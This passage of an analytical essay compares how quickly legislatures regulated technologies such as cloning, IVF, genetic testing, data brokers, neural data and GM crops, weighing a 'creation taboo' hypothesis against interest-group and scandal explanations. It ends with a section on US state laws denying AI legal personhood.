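Britain fits the hypothesis well. Parliament banned reproductive cloning five years after Dolly, and the 1990 Act had already stopped clinics from altering an embryo's genes. Laws protecting rights came late. Parliament passed a general data protection law, which also covered data brokers, in 1984 and added a right to challenge automated decisions in 1998. Police were using facial recognition long before any statute dealt specifically with it. The one exception is IVF, which Parliament took twelve years to regulate.

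The United States fits the framing badly. Congress took fourteen years to pass even a reporting law for IVF clinics and has never banned cloning, but it regulated credit bureaus and credit scoring early, at least when measured from the date of wide use. The second American count excludes cloning because there is neither a use nor a rule to measure. If the 2015 spending rider on edited embryos is not treated as a binding rule, the American count from demonstration falls to four of seven.

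The hypothesis fits the United States better if state and city laws are counted along with those of Congress, and neither way of counting is obviously wrong. By October 2005, twelve states had banned reproductive cloning, and up to seven of the twelve had also banned research cloning, according to a list in Rothmayr Allison and L’Espérance (2006), in *Courts and the Biotechnology Revolution*. Counting state and city laws adds California's cloning moratorium and Louisiana's 1986 law on IVF embryos, which raise the American score, measured from demonstration, to seven of seven.

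The ten-year cut-off is also arbitrary. With a fifteen-year cut-off, IVF would count as a success for the hypothesis in both countries. Under most of these changes, the hypothesis still does better when time is measured from demonstration, and better in Britain than at the US federal level, but this is a modest result.

### Genes, brains and lasers

The sacred cases in the table all involve human embryos, and the rights cases all involve information, so the table can't separate the effect of framing from the effect of the kind of technology. Separating them would require a biological technology that people debated as a matter of rights, or an information technology that people debated as something sacred.

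The first kind of case is genetic discrimination, such as when an insurer or employer rejects a healthy person because a test shows a high risk of future disease. Researchers found a marker for Huntington's disease in 1983, and it soon became possible to tell some people that they would probably develop it. A test for inherited breast cancer risk went on sale in 1996. The objection was about equal treatment, although the technology was as biological as cloning.

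Representative Louise Slaughter introduced a federal bill in 1995. The Senate passed versions of it by 95 votes to 0 in 2003 and 98 to 0 in 2005, but the House passed neither. President George W. Bush signed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in May 2008, 25 years after the Huntington's marker was found and about twelve years after the breast cancer test became available. By then most states had passed their own laws, beginning with Wisconsin in the early 1990s.

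The bill took thirteen years to pass despite having almost no declared opponents, which is consistent with the idea that lawmakers can put off dealing with harms framed as rights violations. Canada and Germany fit the same pattern. Canada banned heritable editing in 2004 and genetic discrimination in 2017. Germany banned heritable editing in 1990 and restricted the use of genetic tests by employers and insurers in 2009. Both countries banned heritable editing before anyone could do it well, and years before they restricted genetic discrimination that companies could already practice.

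But Congress eventually passed the genetic discrimination law, and it never passed a ban on cloning. Supporters of the discrimination law could accept a partial statute, which covers health insurance and jobs but not life and disability insurance, while supporters of the cloning ban mostly refused to compromise. Belgium restricted insurers' use of genetic data as early as 1992, and the Oviedo Convention of 1997 prohibits genetic discrimination in Article 11 and heritable modification in Article 13. Governments adopted both of the convention's rules together, so the difference in framing did not affect their timing.

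Neural data (recordings of activity in the brain or nerves) are the reverse case. They are personal information, like the contents of a databank, but campaigners for legal protection have spoken of the sanctity of the mind. Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment. Colorado added neural data to the sensitive categories in its privacy law in April 2024, and California did the same that September.

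Companies began selling brain-wave headsets to consumers around 2009. Chile acted about twelve years later, and Colorado and California about fifteen years later, compared with 49 years for data brokers. One would expect this difference if speaking of the mind as sacred led to earlier laws. However, Colorado and California already had general privacy laws, so their legislators only had to add a category to a list, while Vermont had no such law to amend in 2018. The laws also let people consent to sharing their neural data, which a legislature that held the mind strictly sacred would probably not allow.

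Chile's lag is an absurd 92 years by the other clock, which starts in 1929, when Hans Berger published the first recordings of human brain waves. That is longer than any lag in the table.

Blinding lasers fit neither group, because they create no life and collect no data. In October 1995, governments adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering. The protocol prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The ban came 35 years after the first working laser but before any confirmed use of a blinding laser in battle, though a Chinese manufacturer had begun to advertise one in 1995.

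Campaigners argued that deliberately blinding a soldier for life was a cruelty that no military purpose could justify. Governments accepted this argument before there were many victims, much as they accepted the objection to cloning. This suggests that if moral revulsion speeds up law, the revulsion doesn't have to come from a creation taboo. The ban on blinding lasers also required armies to give up little. They could still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle an enemy, and the protocol does not cover blinding that happens as a side effect of those uses.

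### Modified crops in Europe and the United States

Genetically modified crops show how different governments regulated the same technology. Scientists produced the first modified plants in 1983, and farmers began growing modified crops on a large scale in 1996. In 1990, six years before wide use, the European Community adopted a directive that required official consent before anyone released a modified organism into the environment. In the United States, the Reagan administration decided in 1986 that existing laws were enough. Congress passed its first statute aimed at modified food in 2016, and that statute requires only disclosure.

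Moral objection alone can't explain the difference. Inbar and colleagues found that most opponents of genetically modified food on both sides of the Atlantic say they would ban it whatever its benefits. In a 2019 conference talk, they did report that a larger share of the public opposed it in France and Germany than in the United States. But the European directive came before the major public dispute over modified food, which began when American soya reached European ports in 1996.

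Jasanoff (2008), in *Trading Uncertainties*, attributes the difference to what officials thought they were regulating. American regulators framed biotechnology as a stream of *products*. On this view, regulators should judge a modified tomato like any other tomato, by its properties rather than by how it was made. Leading molecular biologists supported this frame by stressing the technique's precision. British and European officials framed biotechnology as a *process* that needed its own oversight because its effects were uncertain. In Germany, partly under pressure from the Green Party, officials also worried about a *programme*, an alliance of science, industry and the state that might abuse its power.

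All three frames affected the law, which supports the general idea that framing matters, but none of them is mainly about the sacred. The European frame was about uncertainty, and the additional German worry was about power, much like the worry over databanks.

Jasanoff traces the frames to older habits of government. Americans tend to leave innovations to the market and the risk to private companies, and they kept this approach even after several expensive episodes in which modified material contaminated ordinary crops. The British state pays for nearly everyone's medical care, so it has to deal with the consequences when an innovation fails. In Germany, she argues, memories of past abuses of science made officials want firm legal lines, and they feared that allowing exceptions would cause a *Dammbruch*, or bursting of the dam.

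The United States complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 that Europe had no scientific grounds for halting approvals of genetically modified crops. In 2006 a panel agreed that Europe had maintained an unlawful moratorium from 1999 to 2003. Governments had stopped approving applications without any European legislature voting for a moratorium, so a list of statutes would miss the strictest period of European policy.

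Jasanoff also points out that the same country could be strict about one technology and lenient about another. British policy was permissive towards embryo research and cloning for research, but the British public rejected genetically modified crops more firmly than the public elsewhere in Europe, despite their government's support for the crops. The United States let modified crops spread with little dispute while it fought for years over cloning and stem cells. *Regulating Red and Green Biotechnologies in Belgium* (Varone and Schiffino, 2004) reports that Belgium regulated modified organisms more heavily than assisted reproduction, and attributes the difference partly to the close-knit group that ran biomedical policy. A human embryo is ordinarily considered more sacred than a field of maize, but British and Belgian law gave scientists more freedom with the embryo.

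### Combinations of causes in eleven countries

If sacred framing coincides with early law only sometimes, it may lead to early law only when combined with other causes. Researchers can use qualitative comparative analysis, which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in the 1980s, to look for such combinations instead of estimating the average effect of each cause.

In the simplest version, researchers give each country a 1 or a 0 for every possible cause and for the outcome. They then list the combinations that occur and shorten the list by logic. Suppose that countries where doctors regulate themselves have permissive fertility policies, both where one party can govern alone and where parties must share power:

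doctors regulate themselves AND parties share power → permissive

doctors regulate themselves AND one party governs alone → permissive

The two lines reduce to one because policy is permissive where doctors regulate themselves, with or without power-sharing. If only the first line were true, self-regulation would lead to permissive policy only when combined with power-sharing. The final list may contain several routes to the same outcome.

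Varone, Rothmayr Allison and Montpetit (2006), in *Regulating biomedicine in Europe and North America*, applied the method to assisted reproduction in eleven countries. They found that explaining policy required considering the wishes of the people involved and the political institutions together. They stress five factors: party politics, self-regulation by doctors, the mobilisation of interest groups, the number of institutions involved, and whether a majority can decide alone or must share power. Different combinations of these factors go with four ways of making policy. A country may avoid a decision, leave it to an elite, arrange a compromise between rival camps, or consult widely after groups have mobilised.

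The five factors do not include the strength of moral objections, although parties and interest groups can bring such objections into politics. The study also explains the design and strictness of countries' policies, not their timing. Eleven countries are also few for the method, because five factors that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so the outcomes of at least 21 combinations cannot be observed.

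The same group later extended its work to modified crops. Snow (2014), in *Failure to Reproduce*, a thesis on Canadian fertility law, recounts that the researchers tested whether policy depended on the sector, the country or international pressure, and found none of these explanations satisfying. They concluded that explanations of biotechnology policy "cannot rest on a single theoretical approach". This weakens the case for any single-cause hypothesis, including the one about creation taboos.

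Snow objects that these studies give each country a single grade for everything from IVF to cloning. They classed Britain as permissive, for example, although it limits payments to surrogates and egg donors. They also look almost entirely at national governments and so miss what provinces, courts and medical associations do. A study of timing would have both problems. In Canada, the date when IVF was regulated depends on whether the study looks at Parliament, Quebec or the doctors' own guidelines.

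In Canada, framing influenced which reproductive technologies Parliament banned and which it licensed. A royal commission set up in 1989 treated some, such as cloning, as morally harmful and wanted to make them crimes. It treated others, such as IVF, as useful medicine that needed regulation. Parliament followed this plan in 2004 and put both parts in a single Act, so the bans passed no sooner than the licensing provisions.

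Quebec challenged much of the Act in court, so the federal government delayed the licensing rules, while the criminal bans already applied. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down most of the Act's regulatory provisions by five votes to four, because they dealt with beneficial medicine and therefore with health care, which the provinces run. The criminal bans, which fell under the federal government's power over criminal law, remained in force. In this case the moral frame did not get the bans passed sooner, but it helped them take effect first and stay in force.

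In Ragin's method, a cause is sufficient if the outcome always follows it, and necessary if the outcome never occurs without it. Sacred framing is not sufficient for early law, since Italians debated IVF in religious terms for 25 years before parliament passed a statute. It isn't necessary either, since Congress regulated credit scoring 13 years before most lenders could buy a general-purpose score. Any influence it has must depend on other conditions.

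### Parties with and without a religious divide

Political scientists who study morality policy have concentrated on one such condition, the party system. Morality policy covers issues such as abortion, euthanasia and same-sex marriage, on which people disagree about basic values rather than about the best means to a shared end. Most of this research is about why such issues become political conflicts in some countries and get little attention in others.

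In *The Two Worlds of Morality Politics*, Green-Pedersen, Engeli and Larsen divide Western European countries into a "religious world" and a "secular world". In the religious world, which includes the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland, parties already compete over the place of religion in public life, often because there is a Christian Democratic party. They extend that competition to new issues such as embryo research. In the secular world, which includes Britain and Denmark, parties don't compete over religion, so they have little to gain from such issues and tend to leave them to individual members.

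Thomson (2013), in *Book Review*, describes the book that grew out of this work, which uses evidence from party manifestos and parliamentary activity since the 1960s. In Spain, all five moral issues studied became party-political. In Britain, the Liberal Democrats' manifestos since 1964 mentioned only one of them, and only once. Assisted reproduction and embryo research caused the least controversy in both countries. Thomson attributes this in Britain largely to the Blair government's habit of presenting them as opportunities for British science.

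The theory is about conflict, but if sacred objections speed up law by making an issue political, countries in the religious world should also have regulated IVF sooner. The dates of the first comprehensive statutes show no sign of this. Spain passed one in 1988, Switzerland in 1998 and the Netherlands in 2002, about 10, 20 and 24 years after the birth of Louise Brown. The two secular countries, Britain and Denmark, took 12 and 19 years. Five countries are too few to settle the matter, and Swiss voters had already put limits on reproductive medicine into their constitution in 1992.

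A religious population does not guarantee early law either. *How Religion Becomes Political or Unpolitical*, by the same three researchers, argues that a country's religiosity does not indicate how strict its morality policies are, because devout countries can have permissive laws and secular countries restrictive ones. In Ireland, for example, clinics had offered assisted reproduction since 1987, but the country still had no law specifically about it when McDermott, Ronan and Butler (2022) compared it with other developed countries in *A comparison of assisted human reproduction (AHR) regulation in Ireland*. The Irish parliament passed a statute in 2024, 46 years after the world's first IVF birth. Knill and his co-authors studied Western European reforms from 1960 to 2010 and found that Catholicism had no direct effect on the content of morality policy but could slow change.

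Those reforms mostly loosened old restrictions, so delay kept bans in place longer. A new technology has no old ban, so delay leaves clinics free to use it. The same reluctance to legislate can therefore keep abortion illegal and IVF unregulated.

*Religious tides* (Fernández‐i‐Marín, Budde and Heichel, 2018) argues that religion's effect on morality policy changes over time. For the hypothesis to hold, that effect would have to be strong while a technology is new, because that is when a creation taboo is supposed to make legislators act quickly. Even then, religion could influence what a law says without making it pass earlier.

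A chapter in the book that Engeli edited with Green-Pedersen and Larsen places the United States in the religious world as well. AICGS (2011), a Washington institute that studies Germany, traces the American dispute over embryos to the abortion conflict of the 1980s, which set Catholic and most evangelical leaders against scientists, biotechnology companies and patients' groups. That polarisation led members of Congress to introduce dozens of cloning bills but kept Congress from enacting a ban. Politicising an issue puts it on the agenda sooner but also gives each side a reason to block the other's bills.

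Other researchers support the division into two worlds, but with reservations. *Is morality policy different?* (Studlar, Cagossi and Duval, 2013) examined five moral issues in 18 West European democracies. The religious divide captured important differences between the countries, but the result depended on how the countries were grouped. Hurka (2018) thinks the theory would explain more if it also considered whether the parties or the parliament as a whole handled an issue. Powell's bill on embryo research shows why this might matter, since a large majority of MPs backed it but it still ran out of parliamentary time.

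### Famous cases and forgotten ones

The seven cases behind the counts are famous partly because of their timing. People remember the response to Dolly because it was quick, and complain about data brokers because the response was slow. A sample chosen from memorable contrasts will tend to confirm whatever idea made them memorable.

Donor insemination is the sort of case that gets left out of the table. Doctors had used donated sperm since the nineteenth century, and religious leaders strongly condemned it. In 1948 a commission appointed by the Archbishop of Canterbury recommended making the practice a crime in Britain. Parliament did not do so, and clinics needed no licence for it until the 1990 Act took effect. Donor insemination interfered with the making of life and drew explicitly sacred objections, yet it went unregulated for about a century. It clearly contradicts the hypothesis on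 both clocks, and there may be other cases that nobody lists because no law followed.

Hindsight also affects the coding of frames. A coder who knows that cloning drew a quick response will naturally quote President Clinton on the miracle of life, while one who knows only the documents might give equal weight to his ethics commission, which worried about the safety of the child. Religious objections can also be expressed in secular terms. Engeli, Green-Pedersen and Larsen call such arguments "unsecular", as when a politician appeals to nature or family values without mentioning God. Snow notes that they admit these are sometimes hard to tell apart from openly religious arguments. A coder who counts every appeal to "human dignity" as sacred will find far more sacred cases than one who doesn't.

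A better study would start with a list of technologies compiled for another purpose, such as an index of inventions, so that legal history did not influence the selection. Researchers would remove dates and outcomes from the debates and have at least two people code each debate independently. They would also have to include technologies that still have no rule. A lag of "30 years so far" is a minimum, and leaving out such cases would make slow regulation look faster than it is. Medical statisticians face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and their methods would work here.

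Even then, countries would not be fully independent cases, because legislators copy one another, and a rule shared by many countries may reflect a single original decision. One European directive produced crop rules in every member state, and the Council of Europe's treaties spread the same clauses on cloning and gene editing across much of the continent.

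## What other differences could explain the timing?

Cloning and data broking differ in several ways besides the feelings they provoke, and any of these differences could have produced the contrast in timing without a creation taboo. A ban on cloning babies costs almost nobody any money, while a law on data brokers threatens an established trade. Police forces buy data, but governments have no use for cloned babies. A cloned baby would also be an identifiable person, whereas someone harmed by a broker's profile may never find out.

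### Who pays and who gains

In 1980 the political scientist James Q. Wilson published *The Politics of Regulation*, a study of nine American regulatory programmes. According to DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982), Wilson looked at whether the costs and benefits of a rule fall on a small, identifiable group or spread across the population. A small group with a lot at stake will hire lobbyists, while people who each gain or lose a little will probably not hear about the bill.

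| Benefits of the rule | Costs of the rule | Wilson's name for the politics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread widely | Spread widely | Majoritarian | Ban on cloning babies |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group | Limits on insurers' use of genetic tests |
| Concentrated | Spread widely | Client | Tax break for one industry |
| Spread widely | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial | Restrictions on data brokers |

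New rules are hardest to pass in entrepreneurial politics, because the people they would hurt are organised and the people they would help are not. Wilson thought such a rule usually needs a campaigner, whom he called an "entrepreneur", to turn a scandal into pressure on legislators. His typology therefore predicts quick bans on cloning babies and slow laws on data brokers, whatever moral language people use.

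*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, Cameron's teaching chapter on interest groups, counts 13,776 organised interests in a 2006 directory of Washington lobbyists. Corporations and trade or professional associations made up 52 per cent of them, and public-interest groups 4 per cent. Cameron gives "future victims of gun violence" as an example of people who cannot organise, because they don't yet know who they are. People who will be harmed by a wrong entry in a data broker's file cannot organise for the same reason.

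If organised opposition delays privacy laws, they should pass quickly when industry doesn't object, and at least one did. In 1986 Congress extended the wiretap law to email and cellular calls, three years after American companies began selling cellular service. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988* (1988) lists leading telephone and computer companies, the Direct Marketing Association and the Justice Department among the 1986 law's supporters. The taboo hypothesis predicts a late law here, because the whole debate was about privacy.

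An industry that cannot stop a law can still bargain over its terms. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, for example, protected credit bureaus from most defamation or negligence lawsuits over what they disclosed under the Act. Dickinson expects similar bargaining in technology law generally, because the best-organised companies help write the rules meant to restrain them.

Wilson's scheme has a weakness when applied to new technology. The legal scholar Peter Schuck, whose review DeLong cites, asked what happens when nobody knows who will bear the costs and who will benefit. When German legislators banned embryo editing in 1990, they could not have known whose profits they were preventing, which probably made the ban easier to pass.

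Cameron objects that the distribution of costs itself results from politics, and prefers to ask only which side is organised. A data-broker law would have cost the industry a great deal in 2014 partly because Congress had not regulated the trade in 1974. Organised opposition can therefore be a result of late regulation as well as a cause of it.

### Grants, licences and laboratories

Governments can also act faster when they already have some power over the people doing the work. A public funder can attach conditions to its grants without waiting for a statute. A licensing body can threaten to close a clinic or end a doctor's career. If only a few laboratories can do the work, officials know where to send inspectors. The NIH controlled recombinant DNA research through its grants, and the HFEA controls British embryo research through licences.

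Data brokers need no grant, professional licence or special building. Until Vermont set up its register in 2018, American officials could not list the companies in the trade.

This explains early guidelines better than early statutes. The United States has about 500 fertility clinics, roughly the number of brokers on California's register. The clinics have street addresses and doctors who need a licence to practise. Congress could easily regulate them but has mostly chosen not to.

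Existing controls can make a new law seem unnecessary. In January 2009 Nadya Suleman, a Californian, gave birth to octuplets after her doctor transferred twelve embryos, and the case caused national outrage. California's medical board revoked the doctor's licence in 2011, but Congress set no limit on the number of embryos a clinic may transfer.

### When the government is a customer

A police force or welfare agency that relies on a technology will resist limits on it, and legislators usually listen to the police. If this resistance delays regulation, restrictions on private or foreign users should pass more easily than restrictions on the government's own use.

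Two votes in the House of Representatives in 2024 come close to a controlled comparison. In March the House voted unanimously to stop data brokers from selling sensitive data to foreign adversaries. In April it voted on a bill to stop American police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Biden administration opposed the bill, which passed 219 to 199, and the Senate never voted on it. Both bills restricted what brokers could sell, but the second would have taken a source of information away from the American government.

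Something similar happened in 1988, when senators drafted a video rental privacy bill. The bill also protected library records, because its sponsors thought what people watch and what they read were closely linked. At the time, the FBI was asking librarians to report on readers who might be Soviet agents. The Senate Judiciary Committee dropped the library section because it could not agree on how the protection would apply to law enforcement.

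Governments sell data too. In 1994, Congress restricted the release of driver's licence records after stalkers and opponents of abortion used them to find people's homes. South Carolina challenged the law, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 2000, noting that Wisconsin alone had been earning about $8 million a year from such records.

A government may also pass an early law to permit its own use of a technology. In 2014, a Dutch law authorised SyRI, a system that linked files from several agencies to identify people likely to commit benefit fraud. A court in The Hague stopped the system in February 2020 because it violated the right to private life. A table of first laws could list the 2014 law as early regulation of scoring, although it mainly allowed officials to score people.

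### Victims with names and dates

In September 1987, while the Senate was considering Judge Robert Bork for the Supreme Court, a weekly Washington newspaper published a profile of him based on the 146 films his family had rented from a video shop. The films were dull, as Bork later joked, but the article appalled members of the Judiciary Committee. Senator Alan Simpson said it "seems more real than anything I know about the right to privacy". Within a month, a member of the House introduced a video privacy bill. *House OKs Video Privacy Protection Bill*, in the Los Angeles Times, described the bill as "an outgrowth" of the hearings on Bork. It passed both chambers by voice vote.

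President Ronald Reagan signed the Video Privacy Protection Act on 5 November 1988. It prohibits video shops from revealing what a customer has rented, except in limited circumstances such as with the customer's written consent or under a court order. Customers can sue over violations. The law came about eleven years after Americans began renting videos, but only thirteen months after the article.

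| Event | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Killing of Judge Salas's son, 2020 | New Jersey law on judges' addresses | 4 months |
| Paid surrogate birth, 1985 | British ban on commercial agencies | 6 months |
| Dolly, 1997 | California's cloning moratorium | 7 months |
| Jacobs's kidney plan, 1983 | US ban on organ sales | 13 months |
| Bork's video rentals, 1987 | US video privacy law | 13 months |
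| First edited babies, 2018 | China's criminal provision | 2 years |
| Murder of the actress Rebecca Schaeffer by a stalker, 1989 | US law on driver records | 5 years |
| Dolly, 1997 | US federal cloning ban | None so far |
| Murder of Amy Boyer, 1999 | US general law on data brokers | None so far |

Measured from the scandal that preceded them, laws on offences against the body and laws on offences against privacy took a similar time to pass. The table exaggerates the effect of scandals, because most of these events were included because a law followed. But it suggests that much of the long delay in regulating data comes before the first victim whom people can picture.

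The identity of the victim also matters. Bork and Salas were both judges, and legislators may act fastest when they can imagine themselves as the next victim. Senator Patrick Leahy named himself among the people whose viewing was nobody else's business. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a woman's lawyer in a custody dispute had informally asked for a list of her husband's video rentals, to show that he was an unfit father. That case drew less publicity, and no bill followed.

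Laws that follow a scandal also tend to cover little more than the scandal. The video law let shops sell mailing lists of their customers, as long as the lists did not reveal which films each person had chosen. Selling customer lists is a basic part of data broking, and Congress allowed it even though both chambers were eager to protect privacy at the time.

Regulators pay more attention to visible victims too. Wilson found that officials work hard to avoid catastrophe, and that each agency has its own idea of what a catastrophe is. In DeLong's summary, FDA officials feared another drug like thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, more than the deaths of patients who might have been saved by a drug still awaiting approval. A cloned baby born with defects would be that kind of catastrophe, while ten thousand people each paying slightly too much for a loan would not.

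However, how people react to a visible injury also depends on what they think caused it. Marchant and colleagues describe a bathroom cleaner called Magic Nano, which went on sale in Germany in 2006. Within days dozens of users complained of breathing problems, and several went to hospital. Activists called for a worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology. Then the German government announced that the product contained no nanotechnology, and public concern soon faded, although the victims had been just as ill. People had reacted to what the injuries seemed to reveal about a new technology. Taboos could work in the same way, by making an event look like the start of something worse.

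### Data sales as speech

In the United States, the Constitution is an obstacle to data laws because selling information can count as speech. The leading case concerned pharmacy records that show which doctor prescribed each drug. Data companies buy these records and sell them to drug manufacturers, whose representatives use them to tailor sales visits to individual doctors. These visits mainly promote expensive brand-name drugs. To protect doctors' privacy and reduce spending, Vermont passed a law that barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and manufacturers from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented. Academic researchers could still get the records.

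Federal appeals courts disagreed about such laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc.* (2011). One upheld New Hampshire's law, reasoning that prescription data had become a commodity like beef jerky, which a state may regulate as it does other goods. Another struck down Vermont's law. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision against Vermont's law, six to three, in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", as quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Sorrell v. IMS Health*.

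The Court objected mainly that Vermont had burdened one message and one group of speakers. The state could use the records to promote generic drugs, but manufacturers could not use them to promote their own drugs. The Court also doubted that the law protected privacy, since almost anyone except a marketer could obtain the data. The appeals court had suggested that a law against collecting the data for any purpose might have protected privacy. Legislators can get narrow laws past an organised industry most easily, but under *Sorrell* a narrow law may be easier to challenge in court.

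Lawyers still dispute how far the *Sorrell* ruling goes. According to EPIC's *Amicus Briefs*, data brokers cite it against New Jersey's law on officials' addresses, arguing that any restriction on spreading information restricts speech. EPIC's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform LLC* (2025), a brief supporting the law, argues that the ruling covers only restrictions that discriminate against a viewpoint.

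New Jersey's legislature unanimously passed the original version of Daniel's Law after the killing of Judge Salas's son. Judges, police officers and certain others can now tell a company to stop disclosing their home address or unlisted phone number, and can sue for at least $1,000 per violation if it doesn't comply within ten business days. In *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2025), the Third Circuit called the free-speech question "difficult", although the companies concede that the law serves compelling interests. Before answering it, the court asked New Jersey's highest court whether a company must be at fault to be liable. In August 2026 that court held that a claim for actual damages doesn't require a particular state of mind, according to Clark Hill's *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Daniel's Law Contains No Mens Rea Requirement* (2026). The Third Circuit must now decide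 whether the law is constitutional.

Another appeals court struck down West Virginia's version on 27 October 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Court strikes down West Virginia law barring disclosure of public officials' personal data*, reports that the judges objected to the law restricting speech based on its subject. They also noted that officials could sue a company without first asking it to remove their details. Spokeo and other people-search companies are suing Connecticut over a law that lets any consumer delete an online profile, according to Law360's *Spokeo Says Conn. Privacy Law Targets Protected Speech*.

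*Sorrell* was decided in 2011, so it cannot explain why American data brokers faced no law aimed at them during the previous four decades. In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld an FTC order that stopped the credit bureau Trans Union from selling marketing lists drawn from its credit files. *Sorrell* matters more for whether recent laws will survive in court, and it may deter legislators from passing others.

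### The awkward cases again

American IVF is the hardest case for the theory that visible events produce laws. Each birth, including that of the octuplets, was a dated event involving identifiable children, yet Congress did little. Wilson's typology explains this better. Strict rules would have concentrated the burden on clinics and on patients who badly wanted children, while the benefits to everyone else were abstract. The courts also gave clinics some protection. In 1990, after a fertility doctor sued, a federal judge struck down an Illinois ban on fetal experimentation, partly because the ban interfered with reproductive choices.

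Two early databank laws, Hesse's and the US Privacy Act, restricted the government's own files, which counts against the idea that governments protect the technologies they use. But the Privacy Act exempted much police and intelligence work. It also let agencies share records for "routine uses", and the Senate Judiciary Committee later said they had interpreted that term so broadly that it undercut the Act. Wilson's typology fits these two laws well, because they took no revenue from private companies. It fits Sweden's law less well because that law did bind companies, though in 1973 few of them depended on selling computerised data.

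Recombinant DNA had harmed no one, so visible events cannot explain the speed of the response. Federal grants explain the NIH guidelines, since universities had to follow them to keep their funding. Organised opposition from scientists explains why Congress never extended the guidelines and why West Germany took so long. The Cambridge ordinance is an exception, because a city council imposed rules on two powerful universities, Harvard and MIT. The added burden was small, however, since the NIH guidelines already included most of the same rules.

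### Taboo and weak opposition together

Organised opposition explains more of the cases than any other rival explanation. Wilson would have distrusted this ranking. He thought a single explanation of regulatory politics was about as useful as a single explanation of disease, and he stressed that ideas as well as interests shape policy. The cases can be sorted by both opposition and taboo.

| | Few organised opponents | Organised opponents |
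|---|---|---|
| Creation taboo | Cloned babies and edited babies: early bans in several countries | American IVF, research cloning in Congress, American modified crops: late, weak or no rules |
| No creation taboo | Blinding lasers, cellular calls: early rules | Data brokers, licence-plate readers, genetic discrimination: late or no rules |

Where opponents of regulation were organised, a taboo made little difference to the timing. Genetic discrimination is one of these cases because employers' and insurers' associations lobbied against the American bill for years, even though almost no senator voted against it. When few people opposed regulation, rules came early with or without a taboo. But in the cases without a taboo, campaigners or companies had asked for a rule. Data broking also had few organised defenders in the late 1960s, and American legislators ignored it because hardly anyone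 was demanding a law.

A taboo may create that demand. Cameron argues that politicians serve an unorganised public only if they expect it to become angry and to hold them responsible at an election. Cloning gave politicians good reason to expect anger, and since no business depended on cloning babies, voting for a ban lost them no donors. On this account, legislators pass early bans when a taboo gives them a reason to act and opposition is weak. When an organised industry opposes them, the taboo usually leads only to speeches and failed bills.

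The table cannot fully separate the effects of taboo and weak opposition, because a taboo can also weaken the opposition. Investors and respectable scientists avoid work that the public finds monstrous, and in 1997 American biotechnology companies seemed glad to promise not to clone anyone. If the taboo kept a cloning industry from forming, some of the apparent effect of weak opposition is due to the taboo. Weak opposition may also strengthen a taboo, since politicians can more safely call something sacred when protecting it does not hurt their supporters.

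The two explanations predict different outcomes once a ban starts to harm somebody's interests. If a taboo sustains the ban, it should hold even after companies and patients organise against it, but if it has survived only because nobody lost by it, legislators should start to loosen it. The 14-day limit on embryo research has been under this kind of pressure since 2016, and Parliament has not yet changed it. Start-ups are now raising money to make edited babies, so the bans on them face the same test.

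## Which AI risks have been regulated first, and how were they framed?

Artificial intelligence is a new test of these explanations, because most laws on it are newer than the cases that suggested the hypothesis. By date, rules about privacy and fair treatment came before rules about artificial minds, the reverse of what we would expect if creation taboos speed up law. San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition in May 2019. Virginia outlawed the sharing of fake nude images that July, and in January 2020 Illinois began to require employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. The first American rule that resembles a creation taboo, an Idaho law against treating AI as a person, took effect in July 2022.

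Comparing laws by date favours older technologies, however. Measured by the lag between a technology's emergence and its regulation, Idaho acted early. It ruled out legal personhood for machines before anyone had made a serious legal claim that a machine was a person, whereas San Francisco banned facial recognition when the technology was 28 years old.

### Four states that deny machines personhood

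Legal personhood is the status of holding rights and duties in law, which allows a corporation, for example, to own property and sue. Idaho's statute denies it to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, as Kalantry (2025) explains in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee's April 2026 law is the only one of the four that singles out software and machines. Parham (2026) reports in *People Are ‘Marrying’ Chatbots. These Lawmakers Want to Stop Them* that state legislators have introduced 23 bills on AI's legal rights since 2022.

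Kalantry notes that no court has granted an AI system personhood. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to name an AI system as the inventor on his patent applications, but American courts rejected this under existing law.

The Idaho and Utah statutes both look like responses to campaigns for legal rights for rivers and animals, with AI added to the list. In Utah's debate, Representative Brooks argued that "a person is a person, and a tree is not", and went on to discuss animals, streams and the air. Germany's ban on gene editing was also a clause in a law about something else. The sponsors' statements often fit the hypothesis. Tammy Nichols, an Idaho legislator, told Kalantry that natural rights are "rooted in human dignity and the Creator—not algorithms". But she wrote that in reply to a question after the law had passed, so it is weak evidence of why the legislature passed it.

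Other sponsors talk about liability. Cody Maynard, who introduced a bill in Oklahoma, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer and that companies must not be able to blame accidents on it (SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*). In Kentucky, Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, proposed a law to stop people using AI as a shield from criminal liability (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Kalantry opposes AI personhood for much the same reason. If a machine were a person, someone it injured might be able to sue only the machine, which has no assets. She thinks the legislators' reasoning is inconsistent, because Idaho and Utah tie personhood to human genes when they protect embryos but still treat corporations as persons.

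Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, agrees that AI personhood would cause problems but doubts that it is the urgent issue. He told SAN that settling whether a chatbot is a product or a service would help injured people more, because the two have different liability rules.

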